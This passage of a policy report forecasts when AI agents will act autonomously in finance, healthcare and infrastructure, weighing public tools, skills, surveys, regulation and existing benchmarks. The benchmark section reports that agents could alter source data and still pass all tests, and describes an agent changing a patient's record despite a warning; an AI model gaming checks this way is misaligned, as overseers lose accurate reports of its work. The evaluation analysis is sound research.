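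Stein recommends using public tools for an early scan and the slower methods to investigate what it finds. This order makes sense because a regulator can't interview every bank about every possible use. But the ratings are Stein's judgments. Nobody has used all four methods to look for the same new uses and recorded which method found them first.

Web scraping also gets a "yes" for early notice, so the main advantage of public tools is that they are cheap to collect and come in a standard format. The "partly" for high-stakes uses in the last column is more surprising, because AI companies hold the most direct records of what agents do. But Stein expects that these companies don't monitor the highest-stakes uses. If so, a regulator who needs to know about those uses would have to ask the organisations using the agents.

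### Do the tools come first?

The claim of early warning rests on a few examples. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chat service four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August, eight months after the server appeared. A server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared in January 2025, three months before the official version. Eight months could be enough time to do a lot of work on an evaluation, but three months would allow much less.

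These gaps measure the time from an unofficial tool to an official one, not the time to routine use. Agents could take much longer to arrive in a high-stakes setting, which would give evaluation builders more notice, or they could never arrive.

The calendar server also appeared within weeks of the protocol's release, so its lead is partly due to how long large companies took to adopt the protocol. Now a company can publish an official server on the day it launches a product, and an unofficial version may never be built. Official servers already account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the study.

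More importantly, Stein chose examples where a tool did precede an official version, and did not count the tools that led to nothing, of which there are probably many. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces and found that only 49.1% were valid. The rest included placeholders, copies and abandoned projects. Stein's filters should have removed many entries like these, but a working server with one star can still be a student's weekend project.

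Servers also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 464 servers running on the public internet, and 193 of them were unreachable about three days later. Many of these were probably temporary. But a server that disappears may still have been an accurate early signal. For example, people may abandon an unofficial calendar server because Anthropic now offers a better one.

A fairer test would list every product that had an unofficial server by a starting date, such as March 2025, and count how many had an official one a year later. It would also count the official servers that had no unofficial predecessor, since this method would have missed them. It would then compare the results with a simple list of the most popular software on the starting date. Google Calendar would have been near the top of that list, so a forecaster could have guessed that agents would soon use it without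 searching GitHub.

That test could be done with public records, but it would only show whether unofficial tools predict official ones. Testing whether tools predict the use of agents in hospitals or banks would require records of when those institutions began using them. Those records are missing, and testing forecasts based on start-ups would require them too.

### What a list of public tools misses

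Many of the tools that matter most for safety are private. A bank that writes a tool to release payments from its own systems has no reason to publish it. Stein therefore treats the public count as a lower bound, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) leaves out private and corporate registries because outsiders can't find them. The resulting bias is a worse problem than the undercount. If banks keep their payment tools private while hobbyists publish cryptocurrency tools, evaluation builders who rely on public data will focus on cryptocurrency even if most of the money moves through banks.

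Scanning the internet for running servers could find some that GitHub misses, and Stein suggests it as future work. *Exposed by Design* cites an estimate that more than 21,000 MCP servers were reachable over the internet in May 2026. A scan would still miss servers that run on a user's own computer or inside a hospital's network.

General-purpose tools cause a different problem, because their download figures don't show where agents use them. Suppose a clinic has an agent that rebooks patients through the clinic's scheduling website. The agent needs only a browser tool, so theficures would show one more browser tool installation, probably filed under software and IT, with no sign that the agent using it now moves cancer appointments.

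This can affect any field where the work happens on a screen. Somerstep and colleagues found that MCP servers covered at most 33% of the kinds of software that O\*NET lists for occupations. An agent that can use a browser or control a computer may not need a special tool for much of the rest. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads during Stein's study, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that let an agent act. The 90% share for software therefore probably includes a lot of work in other fields.

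The payment scale has the same gap. One of the examples Stein gave Claude was Desktop Commander, a server described as able to run any command and control the mouse and keyboard. The example gives its correct rating as 0 because it isn't focused on payments, but an agent using it could log in to a bank's website and send a transfer if it had the password. The institute's earlier finance scale put unrestricted computer use at the highest level. Neither choice is wrong, since Stein's scale rates what a tool is for and the institute's rates what it could do, but a forecaster who uses only Stein's scale would miss every payment made through a browser.

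AI is also making tools easier to write. The share of new servers with signs of help from an AI coding agent in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the method detects only AI help that leaves a trace in the project's public history. As with start-ups, the signal weakens as building gets easier, because a developer who needs only ten minutes to build a server may do it out of curiosity.

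Agents may eventually write tools when they need them and discard them afterwards, without publishing them. Stein says that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if this happens. As tools become easier to make, the public lists could therefore first fill with servers that nobody uses and later lose the ones that matter.

### Tracking skills instead

To deal with general-purpose tools, Stein proposes tracking skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill can be almost as detailed as a setting. Nothing in the clinic's browser tool indicates healthcare, but a skill for using it might be called "rebook outpatients" and list which website to open, which patients to call first and what to do if no slot is free.

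Skills are already very common, though Anthropic introduced the format only in October 2025. By July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) had found 3,797,117 skill files in public GitHub projects. About half were exact copies of another file, which left 1,877,981 different ones.

The copies might show which skills are spreading, or they might come from a few templates that people copy without using. Skills have no central registry, and developers share them by copying folders, so the collection as a whole has no download figures. The collection also leaves out private projects, where a hospital or bank would probably keep its instructions.

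Skills are also mostly about software. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) compared skills offered for general reuse with skills that people kept in their own projects, and found that 28.5% of the first group and 29.8% of the second fell outside software engineering. The share of MCP tools outside software and IT is similar, although the two studies used different categories. Still, 30% of nearly two million files would be more than half a million skills for other work, which is plenty to search.

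A surge in new skills may reflect fashion more than need. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, studied 40,285 skills on a large marketplace and found that people tended to publish them in short bursts that followed shifts in the community's attention. A forecaster would have to wait to see whether a burst lasted, which would shorten the early warning.

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) come closest to testing Stein's remedy. They used a language model to turn about 888,000 skill descriptions and 18,000 O\*NET tasks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar each skill was to each task. They averaged the results to score each of 748 occupations. Programmers, software testers and management analysts scored highest, and oral surgeons lowest.

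The scores matched a measure of AI's capabilities more closely than they matched actual use of Claude, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.26 (1 would be a perfect match). If people write skills for work that AI can do but most workers don't yet use it for, skills may show where use will grow. But skills could also just repeat what capability estimates already show. The data come from a single month, so they can't show which explanation is right. Lee and colleagues describe the scores as a picture of early adopters, not of the whole workforce.

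The method would also miss the early signs of high-stakes use that evaluation builders are looking for. Each task's score is its average similarity to all 888,000 skills, most of which are probably about software. Suppose someone publishes the first skill for adjusting drug doses, and its similarity to the matching O\*NET task is 0.8. Adding it would raise that task's score by less than 0.000001, while the occupations' scores range from 0.04 to 0.19. Counting the skills that closely match each high-stakes task, and having a person read them, would work better for early warning.

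High-stakes professional work may be underrepresented too. Among occupations that usually require a master's degree or more, scores fell as pay rose, even after Lee and colleagues accounted for whether AI tools could do the work. They suggest that this work may be hard to write down in advance, or that professionals may prefer not to hand it over. A third possibility is that doctors and lawyers write skills but don't post them on GitHub. Whatever the reason, a lack of public skills for prescribing drugs would be poor evidence that no agent will soon prescribe them.

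Unlike every source of evidence considered so far, skills can include instructions about approval. One refund skill might require a manager's approval for anything over $100, while another might instruct the agent to issue the refund and email the customer. Destefanis and colleagues kept the full text of each unique skill, so researchers could search for those that move money, change medical records or operate equipment, and check how many require the agent to ask first. Even if a skill doesn't mention permission, an agent may still ask for it because of its own settings. But a growing number of refund skills that instruct agents to proceed without asking would be a much more specific warning than another thousand payment tools.

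## Which uses in finance, healthcare and infrastructure are likely to come next?

Agents already work in finance and healthcare, and to a lesser extent in infrastructure, but mostly on tasks where a person checks the result. For most settings, evaluation builders therefore need to forecast when agents will start acting without a person approving each action. Start-ups, tenders, surveys and public tools rarely indicate that date, but laws, insurance policies and regulators' plans can help narrow it down.

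### How much autonomy British financial firms allow

Finance has the best evidence, because British regulators now ask firms about autonomy directly. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and that 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. Of the 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. They gave their agents different amounts of freedom, and one firm could give several answers:

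| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The 46% matters more to evaluation builders than the 2%, which made the headlines but represents only about two firms. An agent that follows predefined rules can still act when nobody is watching, like the bank agent that approves every refund under $500.

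According to CIO Dive, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, far above 2%, but the two surveys may differ mainly in how they define autonomy. The share of British firms whose agents do more than support decisions must be at least 46%, and could be as high as 70% if no firm gave more than one of the other three answers. The 58% is within that range.

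They may also define deployment differently. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that around 21% of firms have moved agents beyond the pilot stage. The British figure of 80% includes coding agents and office assistants, which were the most common types. A bank whose programmers use a coding agent counts towards the 80% even if it uses no agents on customer accounts.

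Firms' plans in this survey have predicted AI adoption fairly well so far. In the 2022 edition, 58% of firms used AI and another 14% planned to within three years, for an expected total of 72%. Two years later, 75% used it. In 2024 another 10% planned to start, which would have brought the share to 85%, and the 2026 survey found 86%. The regulators warn against close comparisons because the respondents changed, and these plans concerned AI of any kind, not agents specifically. Still, this record is some reason to take the surveyed firms' plans for agents seriously, and to give them more weight than the Federal Reserve Board's list of planned uses, none of which went live within a year.

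### Customer service, then fraud checks

Customer service is the setting where agents are most clearly about to spread. In the British survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did or planned to within a year, so the number of firms would double by late 2027 if the plans hold. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report by the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes chatbots and virtual assistants that handle routine queries, payments and loan requests.

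The survey's category doesn't separate answering a customer's questions from changing the customer's account. An agent that explains a fee incorrectly can cause a complaint, but one that changes a phone number for an impostor can help a thief take over the account. Some firms already routinely use agents to answer questions. Account changes and small refunds will probably follow by the end of 2027, because a bank can set a limit and let the agent act below it. Identity checks are the main obstacle and what an evaluation should test first.

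In fraud and compliance work, agents mostly prepare decisions for people to make. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank whose agent looks for new scam patterns and writes rules to block them. Fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in a year. These results come from a single unnamed bank, which had a strong incentive to report success.

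The bank built this system itself in three months, so even an evaluation builder who heard about it on the first day would have had only three months to prepare. If the analysts end up approving nearly every rule, the bank may let the agent apply low-risk rules without their approval. A bad rule could then block thousands of honest customers' cards before anyone noticed.

techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) says that agents already detect fraud in live contact centres and that these are production systems, not pilots. techUK represents technology companies, so it has an interest in showing that the products work. Its account is nevertheless compatible with the regulators' more cautious one, because an agent can flag a suspicious call in a live system and leave the decision to staff. Agents that investigate alerts are likely to spread quickly, and agents that freeze accounts by themselves more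 slowly.

### Payments that come from outside the bank

The evidence conflicts most for payments. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced services that let agents pay with a customer's card, and in September Google published a protocol for agent payments. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists agentic payments among the emerging uses of AI, and the number of public payment tools has grown rapidly. Yet in the British regulators' survey, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to initiate payments, even counting plans for the coming year.

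Both can be true because the survey covers only the firms' own agents. A shopping agent belongs to a customer or a technology company, and the customer's bank can process its payments without deploying an agent. A forecaster who relied on the survey would conclude that most banks were years away from handling agent payments, though these banks may already be processing some.

Liability is a serious obstacle. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a discussion at the annual conference of The Clearing House, an American payments company owned by large banks. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for under $100 and it buys a pair for $140. The bank sees an ordinary $140 card payment, so when the customer complains, it can't tell whether the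 agent broke its instructions or the customer changed their mind.

Google's protocol is meant to solve this with a signed record of what the customer asked for. The record would show that the limit was $100, but somebody would still have to decide whether the customer, the shop, the bank or the agent's developer should lose the $40. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system, identified liability and compensation as unresolved, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also discussed restrictions that some institutions have placed on outside agents' access to customer accounts.

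PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA's planned framework will cover agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability, and how transactions are carried out. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The inclusion of social media platforms suggests the FCA also expects people to encounter financial agents outside banks' own apps.

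Agents that make small purchases within a spending limit will probably come first, perhaps by the end of 2027. Agents that pay a company's invoices could follow, since the company can set its own limits and absorb its own losses. Agents that release large payments between banks are likely to take much longer, because a bank that sends $10 million to the wrong account may never recover it, while a shopper can return shoes bought by mistake.

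### Loans and trades

Forecasters need to distinguish agents from automation such as the software that has decided on loans for years. The Financial Stability Board describes models that approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. These models score an application from a set of inputs but cannot phone the applicant, request a missing document or search for more information. An agent could do all three, which makes it more useful but also gives it more ways to fail.

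Agents and other generative AI tools mostly help with paperwork. One medium-sized bank has a tool that drafts credit proposals for small-business loans in 15 minutes, a task that used to take more than a day. The tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, and the staff who approve loans rated more than 70% of its text as valuable. The time saved is a good reason to use the tool, but nearly a fifth of the figures may be wrong, so the bank also has good reason to keep a person in charge.

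Banks are more cautious about using AI in core decisions such as lending, partly because its decisions are hard to explain. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and citing an agent's recommendation would not satisfy the law. Banks are therefore likely to let agents approve small, simple loans before letting them refuse applicants. The change may be hard to see from outside, because a bank could have an agent collect the documents and pass them to its old scoring model. The bank might then report in a survey that the agent only supports the process, even though no person makes the decision.

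Trading looks furthest away, at least at large firms. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that generative AI was trading fully autonomously, although firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in the Chinese news article *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026). As with payments, no more than 9% of firms in the British survey expected to use agents to execute trades within a year.

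These firms have used trading algorithms for decades, so they can't object to automation itself. Developers can inspect the rules a conventional algorithm follows, but an agent may react differently to the same news on different days. Regulators also worry about what many agents might do together. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton researchers in which trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices by responding to one another, without communicating. An evaluation of one agent alone could miss this kind of harm. The Bank of England is studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets through Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements.

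The forecast for trading is uncertain despite the clear statements from large firms. A small hedge fund could give an agent control of its trading tomorrow and would have no reason to announce it. People also trade cryptocurrency outside the firms that regulators survey, and Anthropic's usage data already include agents set up to trade it.

### What could speed banks up or slow them down

A bank's risk department can delay an agent's deployment more than the law does. Regulators held roundtables with firms in late 2025, and RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk teams and traditional methods of checking models were slowing deployment. Those methods suit a credit model that always gives the same application the same score, but they are poorly suited to an agent that can take different steps each time. If regulators accept newer testing methods, deployment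 could begin in several settings at once.

*The Mills Review*, the FCA's study of how AI might change retail finance, argues that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but it also argues against rushing to write rules. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance is stricter. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to the Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped its draft advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

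Accidents could also delay deployment. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents as further evidence that agents are hard to control. A single large loss at one bank could lead other banks to restore the approvals they had removed. Forecasts based on counts of start-ups or tools would not predict this.

Banks may have few independent tests to draw on when they decide. In the British survey, 81% of firms relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about outside AI systems, and only 24% said they understood those systems in depth. Around half monitored their AI systems continuously. If many banks buy the same agent from one supplier, an evaluation of that agent could therefore be useful to all of them, including those that would never build a test themselves.

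### Healthcare administration before medical decisions

The official US hospital survey covers AI in general, so it provides little evidence about how autonomously the software acts. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US government's health technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Among those hospitals, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and for scheduling from 51% to 67%. This software might only estimate which patients will miss an appointment, without contacting them or changing the calendar.

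The growth is still a useful clue, because a hospital that uses predictions in its scheduling system has already dealt with some of the privacy reviews and technical work that an agent would need. The survey results also match what companies are selling. UnityAI, Amazon and Epic all offer agents for administrative work, and none of these products depends on a regulator allowing software to practise medicine.

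Scheduling is therefore likely to come first. Some agents already book and change routine appointments, and several large hospital groups will probably use them for this by the end of 2027. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. The agent needs permission to write to the records system, where each clinic may have its own rules about who can see which doctor. It also has to recognise patients who need to be seen urgently.

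Billing should follow closely. An agent can read a doctor's notes, choose the codes that describe the treatment and prepare a claim for the insurer. A mistake rarely injures anyone, but a hospital that knowingly sends false claims to a government programme can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. Hospitals may therefore let agents submit small, standard claims and have people handle expensive ones. They will also be slow to learn whether the agents are accurate, because an insurer may dispute a claim months after it is submitted.

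Hospitals and insurers are likely to adopt agents at different speeds for insurance authorisation, in which a doctor must get an insurer's agreement before treating a patient. A hospital's agent can collect the evidence and submit the request. Under a federal rule, many American insurers must offer a standard electronic interface for these requests by January 2027, though the rule doesn't cover drugs or many employers' insurance plans. Even so, forecasters can use the deadline to predict when an old system should become easier for agents to use, which they can rarely do years in advance.

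Insurers face different legal rules for approving and denying care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. In January 2026, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, began a pilot in six states that uses AI to help review requests for certain treatments. The pilot also requires a clinician to make any denial. Insurers can therefore automate approvals long before they can automate denials. Requiring a clinician protects patients only if the clinician actually reviews the case. If an agent recommends 300 denials a day to one doctor, an evaluation should measure how many of its wrong recommendations the doctor catches.

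### Triage and prescriptions

AI agents are starting to do triage as part of scheduling, because phone agents like Amazon's have to judge which calls are urgent. This is partly unnoticed, since a hospital may describe such an agent as a receptionist, and a forecaster who searched for "triage agents" would not find it.

An agent that tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home has much more responsibility. If the advice is wrong, the patient's family may sue the hospital or the software company. American law also treats some diagnostic software as a medical device that needs federal authorisation. Hospitals will therefore probably let agents move patients to more urgent care well before they let agents turn patients away. They are unlikely to use agents routinely for both before 2028.

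Among high-stakes medical uses, prescription renewal shows the strongest sign that AI agents will be permitted. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system can renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system renewed that class on its own. Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

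The 250 reviews can reveal common errors but would probably miss rare ones. If a doctor finds no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, the first 250 would have a 78% chance of containing none (0.999²⁵⁰). Evaluators could look for rare errors by testing the agent on many more invented patients, including some who have developed kidney disease since their last prescription.

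Hospitals elsewhere may not soon follow Utah's decision, because other states have their own rules on who can prescribe. A renewal is also easier than a new prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug. ARPA-H's heart-care agent, which would change existing prescriptions, can't finish its large patient studies before July 2029. Renewals by agents could become routine in a few states by 2028 or 2029, but agents that change doses are likely to come later.

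### Power companies' offices, control rooms and equipment

A power company can use agents heavily without letting them operate the grid. Much of its work, such as answering customers, searching manuals and processing applications, resembles that of any other large company. In 2024 the Californian utility PG&E announced an AI tool for searching technical documents at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. This use is less alarming than it may sound, because an engineer can notice if the tool finds the wrong page. In April 2025 PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, announced that Google would help it use AI to process applications from new power plants.

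Some office work has physical effects, though. For example, an agent that schedules maintenance might move a job on a power line by a day, so that the crew switches off the line while a neighbouring one is also out of service. Thousands of homes could lose power, even though the agent never had access to the equipment. Maintenance planning is therefore a better subject for an early evaluation than document search.

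AI is starting to give advice in control rooms. *California is set to become the first US state to manage power outages with AI* (MIT Technology Review, July 2025) described a planned pilot in which software called Genie would read and analyse outage reports for the state's grid operator, work that engineers had done by hand. The headline suggests much more autonomy than the pilot involved, so a forecaster who counted headlines would have wrongly recorded an agent in charge of outages.

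American reliability standards slow the move from AI agents that advise grid controllers to agents that control the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets these standards, requires grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with people it has certified. An agent can recommend that a controller reduce the flow on a line, but the controller remains responsible for the decision. Bad advice can still cause harm, especially at night or during a storm when the controller has little time to question it. An evaluation could give controllers good and bad recommendations in a simulator and count how many of the bad ones they accept.

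Cybersecurity agencies are even more cautious about letting AI directly control operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes such as opening a valve or disconnecting a power line. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with partners in Australia, Britain and several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises against using large language models to make safety decisions in these systems, and recommends human oversight and a safe fallback for when the AI fails. It also favours sending data out of the control network over letting an outside AI system connect into it, which would allow an agent to monitor the equipment without being able to operate it.

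AI has nevertheless controlled some industrial equipment for years. In 2016 Google introduced an AI system that recommended settings for cooling its data centres, and in 2018 it let the system apply them directly. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the data centre's own controls checked against safety limits. Operators could take over at any time. This was a specialised controller, not an agent based on a language model, but it shows that an AI system can go from recommending actions to taking them within two years.

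Google could move that quickly partly because it owned the building, the equipment and the AI. It would bear much of the cost if the cooling failed, and it didn't need a grid regulator's consent. Agents are therefore likely to control equipment inside factories and data centres long before they control the public grid. An evaluation builder who treated "infrastructure" as one field would miss this difference in timing.

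### The radiologists who kept their jobs

The best-known failed forecast in these fields was about radiologists, the doctors who read medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, but allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress.

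Hinton was partly right about the technology. AI became good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, and many hospitals now use it. But each early product covered only a small part of what a radiologist looks for, and performance often fell when a hospital's scanners or patients differed from those in the tests. Reading images also takes less than half of radiologists' time, according to a study that Mousa cites. They spend the rest on work such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans.

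Liability also mattered. Mousa found malpractice policies that covered a diagnosis only if a doctor had reviewed it. A hospital that let software diagnose patients alone would have had to accept the risk itself, however well the software performed. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

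Hinton's 2016 forecast assumed that hospitals would let AI do what it became able to do. Today's models are far more general than those of 2016, so new forecasts won't necessarily fail in the same way. An agent may be able to read a scan, check the patient's history and write to the referring doctor. But insurance policies may still restrict its use, even if it can do all of this.

### Permission as a signal

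Investment is a weak guide to which uses will come first because it is nearly everywhere. JPMorgan is one of the largest spenders on technology in banking, but it still doesn't let AI decide trades. A forecaster could infer from its spending that agents will be used throughout the bank, but not which part will get them first. Permission, liability and access to old systems vary much more between settings than investment does. For example, a bank may be free to let an agent answer a question today, but an insurer in California can't let one refuse treatment, however much it spends.

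These signals are also harder to fake. A company can easily announce an agent, but an insurer that covers the agent's mistakes will lose money if they are common. Doctronic's insurance is therefore better evidence that autonomous renewals could spread than another funding round would be. Similarly, a hospital accepts more risk when it lets an agent write to its records system than when it only runs a demonstration.

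Regulatory approval alone does not lead to wide use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, but five years later this was still far from standard practice. Clinics had to buy cameras, change their routines and get insurers to pay. A forecaster who predicted in 2018 that the software would be widely used within two years would have been wrong.

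Permission can also come too late to give evaluation builders time to prepare. Start-ups may choose a setting years before agents are deployed there, whereas Doctronic could start as soon as Utah agreed. Evaluation builders therefore need to watch for earlier steps, such as a regulator's consultation, a proposed law or an insurer's draft policy. The FCA's plan for agent payments is useful because it gives early notice, even though the framework is unfinished. Where no law prevents deployment, as with hospital scheduling, an organisation's own managers give permission, and their decision may never become public.

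No published study appears to have tested whether these signals predict the deployment of agents better than investment does. The radiology case and the trading bans fit the idea, but someone who already believed it would choose examples like these. A fair test would be to record every new permission and large investment in a set of settings, then track where agents are deployed.

### A provisional order

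The table gives a judgement for each setting as of December 2026. "Arrival" means that several large organisations routinely let agents take the action without a person approving it each time. For control-room advice, where a person always takes the action, it means routine use of the advice. High confidence means roughly a four-in-five chance that the period is right, medium about three in five, and low about two in five.

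| Setting | Main signal | Main obstacle | Likely arrival | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance** | | | | |
| Answering customers | 16% of British firms do it, 34% with plans | Wrong or misleading answers | Already here | High |
| Small refunds and account changes | 46% of firms have agents that act within set rules | Proving who the customer is | By end of 2027 | Medium |
| Applying low-risk fraud rules | Agent already writes rules that analysts approve | Blocking honest customers | By end of 2027 | Low |
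| Shopping with a spending limit | Card companies' services, planned FCA framework | Who pays for mistakes | By end of 2027 | Medium |
| Approving small business loans | AI drafts credit proposals | Data errors, explaining decisions | 2028–2029 | Low |
| Releasing large bank payments | At most 9% of firms initiate payments or plan to | Losses that are hard to reverse | 2030 or later | Medium |
| Deciding trades at large firms | Four leading firms do not allow it | Unpredictable behaviour, many agents reacting together | 2030 or later | Low |
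| **Healthcare operations** | | | | |
| Booking and changing appointments | Products from several suppliers | Access to records, spotting urgent cases | By end of 2027 | High |
| Submitting standard bills | Fast growth of predictive AI in billing | Liability for false claims | By end of 2027 | Medium |
| Requesting insurance authorisation | Standard interface due in January 2027 | Incomplete records, insurers outside the rule | By end of 2027 | Medium |
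| Renewing prescriptions | Utah pilot, malpractice cover for AI | Other states' laws | 2028–2029 | Low |
| Deciding how urgently patients need care | Phone agents already pass on urgent calls | Liability, medical-device rules | 2028–2029 | Low |
| Refusing insurance authorisation | California and Medicare require a clinician | The law itself | 2030 or later | Medium |
| **Infrastructure** | | | | |
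| Routine office work at utilities | Document search, grid applications | Confidential data, old software | By end of 2027 | Medium |
| Advising control-room staff | Planned Californian outage pilot | Staff trusting bad advice | 2028–2029 | Low |
| Controlling public grid equipment | Agencies advise against it for safety decisions | Certified operators, isolated networks | 2030 or later | High |

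## Which high-stakes uses already have evaluations, and how long does a new one take to build?

Agents that book appointments, issue small refunds or handle a utility's office work are likely to be in routine use by the end of 2027. Someone who starts building evaluations for them in December 2026 has about a year. Whether that is enough depends on which evaluations already exist and how long a new one takes to build.

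### What benchmarks cover

Most agent benchmarks test computing tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and drew a sample of 10,288 that kept most of the variety. A language model matched each sampled task to fields of work and skills in O\*NET. When two people checked 90 of the matches, they and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

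Computing and mathematical occupations employ 7.6% of American workers but dominated the results. Management accounted for 1.4% of the 19,179 mapped examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%. Most work in these fields is done on computers, including 88% of management tasks by the team's count, so agents could in principle do much of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders prefer work that is easy to describe and check, such as coding. High-stakes settings, where mistakes can take months to surface, are therefore likely to keep having few tests unless someone deliberately chooses to evaluate them.

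In banking, benchmark coverage can look better than it is. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities, then uses the activities to score AI models in 38 areas of banking. Of the 41 activities, 24 have at least one benchmark. The other 17 are mostly physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles or resolving conflicts. Controlling machines and processes counts as covered, but its only benchmark is about household robots.

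Even when benchmarks cover an activity, they can have little to do with the bank's work. A model's score for payments depends entirely on "processing information", and Hudson assigned 328 benchmarks to that activity, including maths contests and a test of understanding music. A model could therefore score well on payments without ever having handled a payment. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, intends the scores only for shortlisting models and warns that few public benchmarks cover compliance or financial crime.

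### Why a high score doesn't mean an agent is safe

An agent can cause harm by completing a task. In an example from *ATBench* (2026), a user tells an agent that lab results are confirmed and asks it to change a patient's COVID-19 status to positive. The agent makes the change and the software returns "success", but the same reply includes a warning that the result is unverified and that another lab record shows a negative test. A benchmark that checked only whether the status had changed would give the agent a full score.

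Benchmarks often check less than the task requires. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, read the test code for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task was to upload a list of users. They wrote a script that scrambled every email address in the list and still passed all six tests. Adding one check that compared the uploaded list with the original caught the changes. If the list had contained patients' medicines, that check could have been the most important part of the evaluation.

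A low score is also hard to interpret. The best agent in *HealthAdminBench* completed 36.3% of its tasks, but that figure doesn't show what went wrong in the rest. An agent that stops halfway through an insurance form wastes a clerk's time, while one that sends the form to the wrong insurer exposes a patient's records. A more capable agent may be more dangerous, because it can finish a fraudulent transfer that a weaker one can't.

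Companies seem readier to publish ability scores than safety results. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents from information public at the end of 2025. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the team found no information about outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published ability scores. Some developers may test their agents without publishing the results. The team gave developers four weeks to correct its entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

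The index leaves out agents built for a single field, so a hospital's scheduling agent would not appear in it. But 13 of its 30 entries are business platforms, many of which let customers build their own agents, and several of these leave the choice of safeguards to the customer. A bank that builds a refund agent on one of them may therefore have little evidence beyond its own tests.

### Finance: many tests of trading, few of everyday transactions

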